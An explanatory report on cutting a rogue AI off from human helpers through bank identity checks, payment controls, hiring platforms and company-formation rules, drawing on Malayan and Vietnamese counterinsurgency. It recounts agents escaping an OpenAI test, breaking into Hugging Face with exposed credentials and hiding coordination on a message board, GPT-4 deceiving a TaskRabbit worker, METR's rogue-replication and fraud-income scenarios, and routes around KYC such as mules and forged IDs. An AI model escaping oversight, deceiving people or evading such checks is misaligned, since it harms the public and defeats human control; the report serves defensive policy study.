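# Denying a rogue AI human helpers through payment, hiring and identity controls

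## Why a rogue AI would need people

Armies fighting guerrillas have often gone after the people the guerrillas depend on, as well as the fighters themselves. A guerrilla band eats food that villagers grow, spends money that sympathisers collect, and hides among neighbours who tell the police nothing. If an army cuts the band off from those people, as British forces tried to do in Malaya after 1948, it may wither without a decisive battle.

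Like a guerrilla force, an AI system that has slipped out of human control might have a support base, meaning people who supply it with labour, money, cover, information or political backing. Governments and companies already have some ways that could limit this support: identity checks on customers, limits on payments made by software, rules for online hiring platforms, digital credentials for AI systems, and efforts to counter persuasion. No single published work sets out the whole scheme, and its parts come from separate literatures on counterinsurgency, financial crime, digital identity, online labour and AI safety.

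A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends outside the control of any developer, owner or user. It would probably be an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as browsers, accounts and wallets. An ordinary agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts and who answers for it. If a fraudster has an agent write fake invoices, he is its principal, and the police can look for him. A rogue AI has no principal. In September 2026, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI described the threshold for loss of control as the point at which humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop the system, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*.

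*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders might detect an escaped AI, but there was no confirmed case to test its methods on. A partial case came a month later, in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits those agents if it means behaving far beyond what OpenAI intended, but fits less well if it implies malicious goals of their own. The agents were out of control for days, but they were trying to get a passing score on OpenAI's test.

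### What people supply

An AI system runs on machines that, for now, people build, power, cool and repair. When an AI rents computing time, the cloud company provides this labor as part of the price. An AI with its own machines, which no provider can switch off, needs someone to sign for a delivery of graphics processors, install them in a rack in a rented unit and come back when a power supply fails.

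A rogue AI would also need somebody to rent the unit that houses its equipment. The parties to a contract must be legal persons, meaning human beings or registered bodies such as companies, and an AI system is neither. A human helper can sign the lease, register a company to own the equipment and be listed as the company's director.

Bank accounts raise the same problem in a stricter form. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require banks to establish who a customer is before opening an account, and to keep checking afterwards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers the ability to pass such a check crucial for a rogue agent to use the traditional financial system. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists identity verification among the few steps towards self-replication where models still fell short. Human criminals have long got round these checks by using money mules, people who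 let stolen money pass through their own accounts in return for a share of it.

Cryptocurrency could let a rogue AI earn and spend money without a bank. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a design in which customers pay an AI agent directly into a digital wallet that it controls. The agent spends the money on computing and storage and keeps a reserve for bad weeks. Once its savings pass a set level, it rents another machine and starts a copy of itself there. The design relies on cryptocurrency because an agent has no natural-person identity to show a bank, so it can buy only from firms that accept cryptocurrency. Stablecoins, which are digital tokens that their issuers try to hold at a fixed value, usually one dollar, would suit such an agent. However, issuers can often freeze these tokens, so the agent would still depend on a company with a legal address.

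People can also help a rogue AI gain access to companies and their systems. North Koreans who took remote technology jobs at American firms under false identities needed US residents to receive the firms' laptops and keep them switched on, so that the workers seemed to be in American homes. An employee inside an AI company could be even more useful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI both require two users to approve access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) points out that a rogue model seeking its own weights would therefore have to persuade somebody or something else to approve access.

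Silence is harder to recognise as something people supply, because it consists of not acting. A technician who doesn't report a strange electricity bill gives the AI another month, whether or not he is loyal to it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's internal teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access, in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. Nobody was shielding the agents, but they gained as many weeks as they would have if someone had deliberately kept quiet.

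A rogue AI could also get protection on a larger scale, from a government that hosted its machines and refused every request to switch them off. North Korea similarly shelters its hackers, who have stolen billions of dollars, so foreign police cannot arrest them where they work.

### Hired, deceived and willing helpers

People supply these things for different reasons, and which controls work on them depends on the reason. Hired helpers do it for pay, and they may know that the client is software and not mind. The website RentAHuman already lets AI agents hire people for errands. Hiring them requires a payment and usually a platform, so the relevant controls are those on who may open an account, send a payment or post a job.

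Deceived helpers do not know whom or what they are helping. An early example, retold in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), comes from the safety testing of OpenAI's GPT-4. Testers at the Alignment Research Center wanted to know whether the model could replicate itself, which would involve getting money, renting servers and setting up new copies. It could not handle the technical side, but it persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to help it past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. It gave the worker a false story about why it needed the help. Press reports at the time exaggerated the episode by presenting it as a machine spontaneously hiring a human, when the exchange took place in a test designed to look for such behaviour. Still, the worker was in an ordinary position, with a plausible request and no way to check who had sent it. This kind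 of deception calls for identification, meaning proof, before the work starts, of which agent is asking and which principal stands behind it.

Willing helpers act from conviction or attachment. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 to Truth Terminal, an experimental chatbot with a following on social media. He knew it was software and owed it nothing. Truth Terminal had a human developer and was not a rogue AI, but the gift shows how little setup this kind of support needs. A willing helper can pass every identity check honestly, using his own name and money, so customer checks do little to stop him. The remaining defenses are to counter the persuasion and to make it easy for friends, colleagues and the helpers themselves to report what is happening.

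People move between these groups. A money mule may answer a fake job advertisement in good faith, realize after a month what the transfers are, and stay for the pay. Hired helpers can also undermine the controls meant for everyone else. If someone lends their documents, account or face for money (a rented identity), the bank verifies a real person and accepts the customer.

### METR's account of rogue replication

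Much of the thinking about how a rogue AI might support itself comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The first version of METR's account dates from July 2023. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI would make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use it to buy more computing power, which could run copies of the AI.

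In November 2024, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* went further and examined how large a population of such AIs could become. It found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth. As an example of how they could make money, it used business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive and gets a company to pay into the wrong account. METR estimated that rogue AIs would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of that market.

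METR's estimate implies a market for business email fraud of at least $4 billion. It depends on an AI capturing 5% of that market, which is a supposition, because METR had no measurement of what share an AI could win against banks, police and human competitors. Business email fraud also requires people at both ends. An employee has to believe the message, and somebody has to hold the account into which the company pays. An AI that earned hundreds of millions of dollars this way would need a fairly large support base, with a steady supply of money mules or compliant company directors. The absence of a decisive barrier does not rule out many smaller ones, and controls on helpers could slow a population of rogue AIs a good deal even if they failed to stop it.

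METR's later judgements were more cautious about the near term. Late in 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it defined rogue replication as the ability to "acquire, maintain, and evade shutdown of the resources" an AI needs to operate independently of humans. In METR's tests, the model had a 50% chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person about 2 hours and 40 minutes. A deliberately aggressive projection raised that task length to 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought even that was too low for rogue replication, mainly because an AI that has to evade law enforcement and fraud teams must be far more reliable than one completing a benchmark. AISI likewise reported in December 2025 that several of the component skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

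According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), by May 2026 agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but probably could not sustain it against a company determined to shut it down. Making money also still seemed difficult for them. 80,000 Hours reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could, and made nothing in four runs. This is weak evidence about whether agents could make money through crime, because open-ended business requires judgement, where these models were weak, while a fraud that works once can be tried on ten thousand companies. Stronger models have also appeared since.

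### Could an AI manage without people?

A sufficiently capable AI might not need any of these helpers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents much of the argument for this. If someone released an AI with instructions to survive and spread, it could support itself by theft, as North Korea partly does, and might improve on North Korean methods while copying itself across scattered data centres. If it stole cryptocurrency, it would not need an employer or, at least at first, a bank. It could also hack computers instead of renting them. In the experiments reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models broke into computers and copied themselves onto them. If the AI could hack robots too, it could do physical work without human help. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scenario in which the AI has subdued resistance and gradually rebuilds the infrastructure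 it needs under its own control.

The July 2026 incident gives the objection more force than it had when these scenarios were hypothetical. According to OpenAI, on 10 July an agent pieced together 14 Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet, all with permission to make changes. Two days later, without paying anyone, agents had administrator-level or similar access across several of the company's server clusters. One agent proposed sending "ONE polite email" to ask a dataset's owner for access, but it asked the other agents to approve or veto the idea because it looked like social engineering. The idea was rejected. The agents got as far as they did by using real people's accounts without those people's help, so controls on hiring or payments would not have affected them.

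Still, each substitute has drawbacks for the AI. North Korea is an imperfect model for a thief without helpers, because its hackers have state backing and rely on people abroad. After they stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, they laundered $160 million within 48 hours, which is alarmingly fast but only about a tenth of what they took. Transfers on a public ledger leave a trail, and issuers can freeze stolen stablecoins. Theft probably works best as a substitute for people when the AI can spend the coins directly on computing, and it helps much less when the AI needs a building or a bank account.

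If a rogue AI steals computing power, the owners of the machines get the bills and may notice. Bollinger and colleagues list billing anomalies and patterns of computer purchasing among the traces an escaped AI might leave. They have most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud providers that host the most capable models, but concede that an AI running entirely on local hardware would give outsiders much less to observe. The July incident is mixed evidence on whether a misbehaving AI is caught quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days after the agents got into its servers, and OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity on 19 July. But the first unauthorised message between agents dates from 12 May, so the wider misbehaviour continued for more than two months inside a company with a professional security team.

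METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. More encouragingly, activity wound down after many of their runs terminated on 12 July. Despite the access they had stolen, the agents were still test runs that OpenAI had started and was paying for, and they had not secured a way to support themselves.

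Robots will take longer to become available than the other substitutes for human helpers. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself treats the necessary robotics as not yet available. A hacked robot is still in its owner's warehouse, where the owner can cut the power, and a few robots cannot maintain an electricity grid or a chip factory.

Denying a rogue AI human helpers can stop it only if its abilities fall within a certain range. An AI below that range cannot keep itself going even with help. One above it can hold stolen machines against determined defenders and command enough robots to maintain them, so controls on people come too late. The controls are therefore useful only until AIs can do both, and nobody has a good estimate of how long that will take. METR expected in mid-2026 that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months. Hacking skill and the supply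 of capable robots may advance at different speeds, in which case an AI could stop needing people to rent it machines and handle its money long before it stopped needing people to maintain the machines.

Within that period, the controls are useful even if human helpers are only quicker or quieter than the alternatives, because losing them would slow the AI down or make it easier to detect. The size of that effect depends on banks, hiring sites and the helpers themselves. Can governments and companies enforce such controls, and how much help would the AI still get?

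## How counterinsurgents cut guerrillas off from the population

The best-known attempt to defeat guerrillas by cutting them off from their helpers took place in Malaya, then a British colony. The colonial government, followed by the government of independent Malaya after 1957, fought the guerrillas of the Malayan Communist Party from 1948 to 1960 in a war that officials called the Emergency. At their peak, the guerrillas numbered seven or eight thousand. Most were ethnic Chinese, and they lived in jungle camps. The Min Yuen, the party's civilian support organisation, supplied them with food, money and news. It drew heavily on people whom officials called squatters, Chinese farmers who had settled along the edge of the jungle without legal title to the land.

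The government's controls depended on one another. A shopkeeper's record of who bought rice is worthless if customers can give any name, so shopkeepers need to check identity cards. Officials can ration food only if they know how many people live in each house. The police can search people for smuggled food only if there is a fence with a gate and a reliable guard.

### Cards, fences and rice

The government in Malaya began by registering the population. The high commissioner, Sir Henry Gurney, reported in *Extract from Despatch No. 5* (1949) that it had taken eight months to give every adult an identity card with a photograph, backed by a thumbprint record. A Communist organiser without a card could no longer pass as an ordinary worker when the police stopped him, and one who had registered had given them his photograph. Gurney wanted officials to ask for the card whenever someone applied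 for a trade licence, a passport or a ration card. According to Hansard (1954), the government kept its own copies of the registration numbers in one central registry in Singapore and 15 more in the rest of Malaya, so villagers remained on record even if guerrillas burned their cards.

Cards did little about the squatters, many of whom lived where police rarely went. In May 1950 Lieutenant-General Sir Harold Briggs, the new director of operations, proposed to move them. Under the Briggs Plan, soldiers and police surrounded a settlement before dawn, put each family and its belongings on a truck, and drove them to a guarded site, later called a New Village. The geographer Kernial Singh Sandhu calculated that the government had moved 385,000 people by the end of 1951 and eventually moved 573,000 into 480 villages (figures reported by Richard Stubbs in *Debating the Malayan Emergency*, 2025).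 Rubber estates and tin mines also regrouped their workers' huts into clusters that guards could defend. Altogether, more than a million people had to move, in a country of five to six million.

Resettlement was meant to end the guerrillas' daily, unsupervised contact with the people who fed them, and food control was meant to limit what villagers could still carry out to them. Ronnie Tan's *Civilians in the Crossfire* (2019) describes the rules for shopkeepers in areas where the army was operating. They could sell food only to customers who showed an identity card, and they had to record every customer and purchase. They could not hold excess stocks of restricted goods, which included food, medicine, torch batteries, cloth, paper and typewriters. In some places people could keep no more than a week's rice at home. Roots' *Malaya ration card for rice, flour, sugar and salt* shows the same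 method in Singapore, where authorised shopkeepers handed out the rations.

Guards searched villagers as they left for work. Labourers could take a bottle of water but no lunch, tea or coffee, because the guerrillas would have welcomed them. Courts enforced the rules with long sentences. A farmer named Phang Seng got three years in prison after guards caught him at a village gate with 227 grams of rice and no permit. He told the court that he had meant to cook it for two sick children at the pigsty where he worked, and that he could not explain this to the Malay guard because he did not speak Malay.

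### How the guerrillas responded

The guerrillas attacked the card system early, targeting the photographers who took the portraits and confiscating and destroying villagers' cards. This did the guerrillas a good deal of harm, because villagers needed cards to buy food and knew who had taken theirs. C.C. Chin, a historian of the party whom Stubbs cites, lists the destruction of cards among the practices that had damaged ordinary people's livelihoods and that the party tried to correct in October 1951.

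They also sabotaged resettlement and killed people who cooperated with it. Violent incidents averaged 507 a month in 1951, according to British records that Jacqueline Hazelton cites in *The “Hearts and Minds” Fallacy* (2017). Smuggling began at once in the villages that the government filled. One old woman walked through a checkpoint every day with two buckets of pig swill hanging from a bamboo pole. The police searched the swill by hand for a month before they found rice inside the pole.

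Not all of the smugglers were sympathisers. Wong Pan Sing, a rubber tapper, received ten years in prison for possessing rice, sugar, cigarettes and medicine. Three guerrillas had given him $18 in local money to buy them and said they would kill him if he refused. Another villager, in Kedah, had died for refusing to buy food. Harsher penalties could do little to deter people like Wong, because the guerrillas were threatening them with death.

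The party changed its strategy in October 1951 with the October Resolutions, which ordered the guerrillas to operate in smaller units, stop sabotage that hurt ordinary people, and grow food in the jungle. The air force spotted the neat rows of vegetables and bombed them. When the guerrillas planted more haphazardly, pilots still found many of the plots. According to captured papers, food shortages had prevented the party from concentrating large numbers of troops. The leadership had withdrawn to the Thai border by 1953, but the Emergency lasted another seven years. Food control seems to have limited the size of the guerrillas' units and where they could live long before it eliminated them.

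### Getting villagers to talk

The controls also changed what villagers could safely tell the government. In *Setting the Record Straight on Malayan Counterinsurgency Strategy* (Manea 2011), Karl Hack, a historian of the Emergency, explains that before resettlement, a farmer seen talking to a policeman risked execution as a "running dog", the party's term for a collaborator. In a New Village everyone dealt with officials regularly, so talking to the police did not stand out. The fence also gave villagers an excuse for not bringing the guerrillas rice, since they could say that the guards would search them. Hack (2021), in *The Briggs Plan*, describes this "cover" for refusing as one of the plan's main purposes, along with weakening the supply lines and forcing guerrillas to approach villages by routes that soldiers could watch.

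Controls were much harsher in the town of Tanjong Malim. In March 1952 guerrillas killed 12 people on their way to repair a sabotaged waterworks nearby, and the townspeople would not say who had done it. General Sir Gerald Templer, who had become high commissioner after guerrillas assassinated Gurney, confined about 20,000 people to their homes for 22 hours a day and cut their rice ration. He then had a questionnaire delivered to the head of every household. The completed forms went to Kuala Lumpur in sealed boxes, which he opened in front of the town's representatives. Since every household received a form, filling one in did not mark anybody as an informer. Tan reports that the answers led to the killing of the local guerrilla leader and the detention of 30 shopkeepers, whom food control relied on to keep its records.

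The government also paid for information. On 1 May 1952 The Straits Times announced a reward of $250,000, in Malayan dollars, for bringing in the party's leader, Chin Peng, alive or for information leading to his capture, but nobody collected it. Offers to ordinary guerrillas worked better. Those who surrendered could earn money by handing over weapons or leading patrols to their old camps, and some wrote leaflets urging their comrades to follow. Surrenders made up about a fifth of the guerrillas' losses in a typical year, before rising steeply after 1957. A guerrilla who surrendered knew where the food dumps were and which villagers filled them, so one surrender could expose a chain of helpers.

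### Did population control win the war?

Hack argues that population control broke the insurgency between 1950 and 1952, before Templer's better-known campaign to win "hearts and minds" with clinics, schools and local elections had much effect. In his view, the October Resolutions were the party's response to the Briggs Plan. Resettlement threatened the large supplies the party needed to build bigger units, so it gave up on building them. Villagers cooperated because it had become the safer choice, though many still resented the government. Sunderland's early study for the American research organisation RAND, *Resettlement and Food Control in Malaya* (1964), also attributes the government's success to resettling half a million squatters and strictly controlling food.

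Stubbs answers that much of this control was not actually in force in 1951. Anthony Short, the Malayan government's official historian, who had access to its secret files, found that barbed wire and perimeter lighting were lacking and that almost no resettlement was complete that year. The guerrillas, Short wrote, merely "might have to walk further" for supplies. The police commissioner called his men's lack of leadership and training dangerous. Many home guards, the villagers who were supposed to help defend the fence, had batons instead of shotguns. Even at the end of 1952, only 17 of the 180 villages that needed perimeter lights had them. Briggs warned in November 1951 that morale might collapse before his plan could take effect.

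Stubbs also doubts that hunger drove the party's change of strategy. Of the nearly 250 guerrillas who surrendered in 1950 and 1951, more than half said they disliked the party's policies and over 40% mentioned internal friction or a sense of hopelessness, but none mentioned a shortage of food. He attributes the October Resolutions mainly to the party's own violence, since slashing rubber trees, burning buses and murdering villagers had turned its supporters against it. In his view, resettlement began to work only later in 1952, when officials focused less on how many people they had moved and more on improving the places where those people lived.

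Hack and Stubbs disagree partly because they use different sources. Hack relies heavily on reports that senior officials sent to London and on Chin Peng's recollections half a century later. The officials had reason to sound hopeful, and Chin Peng, who had reason to blame British strength for his defeat, recalled floodlit, heavily fenced villages in 1951, when most villages had no floodlights. Stubbs gives more weight to local files and to interviews with people who lived in the villages. This local evidence is better on the condition of the fences in 1951, and it supports Stubbs.

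His surrender figures are less decisive. They cover a few hundred people out of several thousand, and a party can have too little rice to assemble 200 fighters even if none of them is starving. By 1954 guerrillas did cite food shortages among their reasons for surrendering. The party's leaders may also have reacted to what they expected resettlement to become, even if supplies still leaked badly from the resettled villages when the leaders met. The improvement after 1952 does not show that better living conditions were responsible, because the controls tightened in the same years. Hack points out that villagers could get a new community centre and a smaller food ration in the same operation.

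On both accounts, the unusual resources behind the controls may also have mattered. The Korean War roughly quadrupled the price of rubber and doubled that of tin, which doubled the government's revenue just as resettlement began. By Hack's figures, 60,000 police, 40,000 soldiers and more than 250,000 home guards faced fewer than 8,000 guerrillas, a ratio of over 40 to one. Even so, Hack concedes that Briggs's attempts to clear the country area by area failed because each operation was too short to stop the local party from recovering.

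### South Vietnam and the wider record

South Vietnam tried something similar on a much larger scale. In early 1962 President Ngo Dinh Diem's government, with advice from British veterans of Malaya, began building strategic hamlets, fortified villages meant to separate peasants from the Viet Cong guerrillas. Many were existing villages with a new fence and ditch around them. According to the Pentagon Papers, the American Defense Department's internal history of the war, Diem's government claimed that by the end of that summer it had finished 3,225 of a planned 11,316 hamlets and that a third of the population lived in them. That would have been more than four million people, over seven times as many as Malaya resettled.

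The totals were a poor measure of whether a hamlet could keep anyone out. In December 1963, the month after officers killed Diem in a coup, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Johnson that the programme was badly overextended in key provinces around Saigon. The Viet Cong had destroyed many hamlets, inhabitants had abandoned others, and the government's own militia had looted or betrayed some. He thought that conditions in the countryside had been deteriorating since July and that distorted Vietnamese reporting had kept the Americans from noticing sooner. Officials in Malaya had also counted people moved before they counted working fences, but they had enough money and staff, and a weak enough enemy, to repair the villages afterwards.

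Resettlement has a poor record elsewhere too. R. Marston, whom Stubbs cites, looked at Vietnam, Algeria, Mozambique and Rhodesia and concluded that the policy had been part of only one successful campaign in modern times. RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010) summarises a broader comparison by Christopher Paul, Colin Clarke and Beth Grill, who scored 20 approaches to counterinsurgency against 30 insurgencies between 1978 and 2008. Governments won only eight of them. The three researchers reached much the same conclusion about resettlement, but judged the goal behind it more favourably.

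Paul and his colleagues distinguished an insurgency's popularity from its tangible support, which is its supply of recruits, materiel, money, intelligence and sanctuary. The two usually went together, because people who liked the insurgents also supplied them. When they diverged, the outcome matched the insurgents' tangible support rather than their popularity. An insurgency with a foreign sponsor or a rich smuggling business could do well without being liked, and a popular one could lose if its supporters didn't provide weapons. Even so, the evidence weighed against both resettlement and escalating repression.

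These findings are compatible, because resettlement is only one way to cut tangible support, and it makes enemies of the people it moves. If supplies still get through the fence, the guerrillas' suppliers are angrier at the government than before. The sample begins 18 years after the Emergency ended, so it does not include Malaya and cannot settle the argument between Hack and Stubbs. With only eight victories and 20 approaches, the comparison also provides little evidence about how any single practice works by itself. RAND found that good practices tended to occur together, and governments that could cut off supplies were probably capable in many other ways too.

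Paul, Clarke, Grill and Molly Dunigan extended the work to 71 insurgencies since the Second World War in *Paths to Victory* (2013). They found that every winning government had reduced the insurgents' tangible support, shown commitment and shown an ability to adapt, and that no losing government had done all three. The book counts Malaya as a victory, but it adds no independent support for Hack's account of how the war turned because, as Stubbs notes, its Malayan case study cites Hack on that point.

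### Coercion, elites and informers

Hazelton thinks most of this literature overstates the general population's role. In her theory, a government defeats an insurgency by making deals with rival elites, such as warlords, community leaders and defectors, who bring it fighters and inside knowledge. It uses them to control civilians by force, which reduces the insurgents' supplies, and to break the insurgents' ability and will to fight. She argues that villagers may know where they last saw a guerrilla, but seldom know about quarrels among guerrilla leaders. In her view, the government doesn't need to be popular or make reforms that benefit everyone.

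For Malaya she cites the fall in incidents to 89 a month in 1954. By 1952 soldiers had to patrol for 7,000 man-hours to see one guerrilla. Her claim that force had defeated the threat by 1949 is hard to reconcile with the peak of violence in 1951. She also counts a measure as reform only if it takes power or wealth from those who rule and spreads it across the population. A village clinic does not qualify, so she can say that Malaya had no reforms while Stubbs says that better services made resettlement work, even though they largely agree that the clinics existed.

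Hazelton limits her theory to insurgents who depend mainly on the population for resources. She notes that insurgents who can sell gems or timber need little popular support. Searching villagers for rice may therefore do little to weaken an armed group that owns a diamond mine.

Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter give civilians a more decisive role in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (2011). Guerrillas are weaker than the army they fight, and survive because soldiers cannot tell them apart from civilians. Their neighbours often can identify them, and the government lacks this information more than any other resource. The rebels can therefore operate only as long as enough people keep quiet.

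Their model has three players. The rebels choose how much violence to attempt, the government divides its effort between force and public services, and civilians decide whether to inform. A civilian compares life under the government, including any services it provides, with life under the rebels, and weighs the risk that the rebels will punish him for informing. Better services make him more likely to inform because he gains more from a government victory. The rebels can respond by threatening informers or by holding back violence that would turn people against them. The model does not assume that anyone is loyal to either side. It resembles Hack's account of Malaya, where fences and police posts made informing less risky well before clinics increased the reward for it.

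The main test used data from Iraq, where American officers had funds to spend on local projects such as repairing wells and schools. Berman, Shapiro and Felter compared this spending with attacks in the same districts over time. More spending was associated with less violence, particularly for small projects and after 2007, when the United States sent more troops. This fits the theory, but the officers did not assign projects at random, and the study measured attacks rather than tips. Andrew Shaver and Shapiro later obtained declassified records of tips. Tips fell after coalition forces killed civilians and rose after insurgents did, which is better evidence that people decide whether to inform partly based on how each side treats them.

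### What carries over to a rogue AI

People who took part in the Malayan campaign warned early against copying it. Small Wars Journal's *Malaya* (2012) quotes several of them speaking at a 1962 RAND symposium. One stressed that an established British administration, a loyal police force and a promise of self-government had made the problem simple. Hazelton adds that the guerrillas had no outside support and that the peninsula was fairly easy to close to smugglers. Few of these advantages would be available against a rogue AI.

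Unlike Malaya's villagers, an online population can't be fenced in. Malaya's government knew roughly where the guerrillas' suppliers lived and could put them behind wire. A rogue AI could write to a pensioner in Leeds and a student in Manila in the same minute, and neither would have to live near its machines. It could also keep approaching people until somebody agreed, whereas a guerrilla who asked the wrong villager risked an ambush. Controls would have to apply where a helper does something for the AI, such as opening an account or renting a server. The Malayan shopkeeper, who had to see a card and record the sale, is a better model for this than the village fence, and know-your-customer rules give banks a similar job.

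Food control targeted a need that guerrillas could not put off for long. An AI has a similar need for computing power, which it requires for as long as it runs, and cloud companies are easier to supervise than thousands of village shops. But money is easier to stockpile than food. Rice is bulky and rots in the jungle, while money in a digital wallet takes up no space and can pay for months of computing at once. An AI that lived off theft or hacked machines would also have its own source of support, like Hazelton's insurgents with a gem mine.

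An AI also has no relatives or home village. Some of the rice that left the New Villages went to family members in the jungle, but a rogue AI would have to find its helpers among strangers, at least at first. Its support base should therefore be easier to break up, but the authorities would also lose some of their best methods. They could not watch its relatives' homes or offer it a safe return to ordinary life. A surrendering guerrilla could lead soldiers to a camp, but somebody who had worked for an AI might know only an online name and a payment address.

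A rogue AI's helpers might need less courage to come forward than villagers did, if a reporting scheme exists and they have heard of it. The guerrillas kept villagers quiet by killing people, which an AI could not easily do from a data centre, although it might threaten to publish somebody's secrets or pay another person to frighten them. But neighbours in a New Village could see who carried food to the fence, whereas a person who does odd jobs for an AI from a bedroom may have no witnesses. If the AI has deceived him, he also does not know he has anything to report.

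Malaya's controls also relied on powers that no democracy is likely to use on internet users. The government detained tens of thousands of people without trial, deported about 30,000 and punished whole towns. Severe penalties partly made up for gaps in the searches, since a villager with a good chance of getting rice past the guards still risked three years in prison. A bank or a hiring site can refuse a customer or close an account, but that is a weak deterrent to a helper who can open another one the next day. Payment and hiring controls would therefore have to catch a larger share of attempts than the searches at the village gates did.

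## Checking customers and stopping payments

Suppose a rogue AI wants to pay a man in Ohio to install graphics processors in a rented unit. It needs somewhere to keep its money, and it may want a company to hold the account. It then has to send the man his pay, possibly through a cryptocurrency wallet, and he has to convert that pay into dollars he can spend. In the United States, somebody could stop this payment at five points.

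| Step | Who checks what | Main US law | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | The bank checks the customer's identity and, for a company, its owners | Bank Secrecy Act | The bank refuses or closes the account and may report the customer |
| Forming a company | A state office takes the filing, and the firm that prepares it may ask for identification | State company law | The firm turns the customer away |
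| Funding a wallet | The exchange that sells the cryptocurrency checks the buyer's identity | Bank Secrecy Act | The exchange refuses the sale |
| Sending | The bank or exchange looks for sanctioned names and unusual patterns | Bank Secrecy Act and sanctions law | The firm blocks the payment or freezes the money |
| Cashing out | The helper's exchange or bank checks the helper and may ask where the money came from | Bank Secrecy Act | The firm holds the money or closes the account |

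The most important measure of each step is its leakage, the share of prohibited attempts that get past a control. Researchers have measured leakage quite well for forming companies and less well for opening bank accounts. For the other steps, they mostly have estimates of how much criminal money the authorities eventually seize, which don't measure leakage.

### Opening an account

Before an American bank opens an account for a person, it must collect their name, date of birth, address and identification number. It then has a reasonable time to verify these, using a passport or driving licence, a credit bureau's records, or both. Online banks usually ask for a photograph of the document and a selfie or short video, and software compares the faces. Banks also check the customer's name against sanctions lists. If the customer is a company, the bank asks who owns at least 25% of it and who runs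 it, and identifies those people as well.

A bank should reject an applicant whose identity it cannot establish, or close the account if it has already opened one. It may also have to send a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, and the law forbids it to tell the customer about the report. The bank keeps checking for as long as the account is open. A student who suddenly receives forty transfers from strangers in a week should draw its attention even if his passport was genuine. Most countries have similar rules because the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has pressed them to adopt its model.

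AI agents now do some of this work for banks. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system that checks applicants for a consumer credit product. It replaced a manual process that took several days and settled about four in five cases on the same day. The lender's auditors found that an out-of-date policy in the system's files had made it demand extra proof from customers who no longer had to provide it. Guda and colleagues also concede that an applicant's text may still influence the model after filtering, so automation gives a hostile applicant a new target.

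*RepliBench*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tested whether an AI could get through such a check by itself. The model had to produce a selfie of an invented person and a matching photograph of an invented identity card, good enough to fool a simple simulated KYC system. Every model failed. Many tried to draw the card from scratch with basic graphics code, and the results were visibly crude.

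The same models did well at many of the tasks surrounding the check. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, choose a suitable machine and handle cryptocurrency transactions, and they had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. *RepliBench* reports that the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task. The institute concluded that without human helpers the models would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system.

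That conclusion is now out of date on forgery. The institute expected a substantial improvement, because better image generators came out soon after it ran the test. By December 2025 it was reporting that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. A real bank's check is harder to pass than the simulated one, since the bank can look for signs of life in a video and ask a credit bureau whether the person exists. But it would be unwise to count on today's models failing the picture test.

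The human enablers matter more, because a rogue AI with a rented identity does not have to forge anything. Recruiters find money mules, for example, by advertising easy work, often as a "payment processor", or by offering cash for the use of an account. The mule uses an existing account or opens one in his own name. When stolen money arrives, he forwards most of it as cash, cryptocurrency or another transfer. Because his identity is genuine, only the bank's later monitoring can catch him, and by then the first transfers have usually gone out.

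Mules are plentiful. In one international operation in 2023, Europol and its partners identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules for every recruiter. These figures include only those that the police and banks found. A rogue AI could do the recruiter's job, which consists largely of sending messages. But each mule's account lasts only until a bank notices the pattern, so an AI that depended on mules would have to keep recruiting new ones.

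### Forming a company

A company can help people stay out of sight because it can own property and hold a bank account in its own name. According to Europol figures reported by Eunews (2026), 85% of the criminal networks the agency studied use legitimate business structures to carry out or conceal their activities. Many launderers use shell companies, which do no real business and cost a few hundred to a few thousand dollars to set up online. International rules require firms that sell shell companies to find out who really owns them.

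Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested whether these firms obey. *Global Shell Games* (Sharman 2014) describes how they and their assistants invented 21 international consultants and sent thousands of emails asking to buy a company. Each email asked what identity documents, if any, the firm would need. Some consultants seemed harmless, while others fit the profile of a corrupt official or somebody raising money for terrorists. The researchers assigned the consultants to firms at random, so any difference in the answers would show how much the firms cared about risk.

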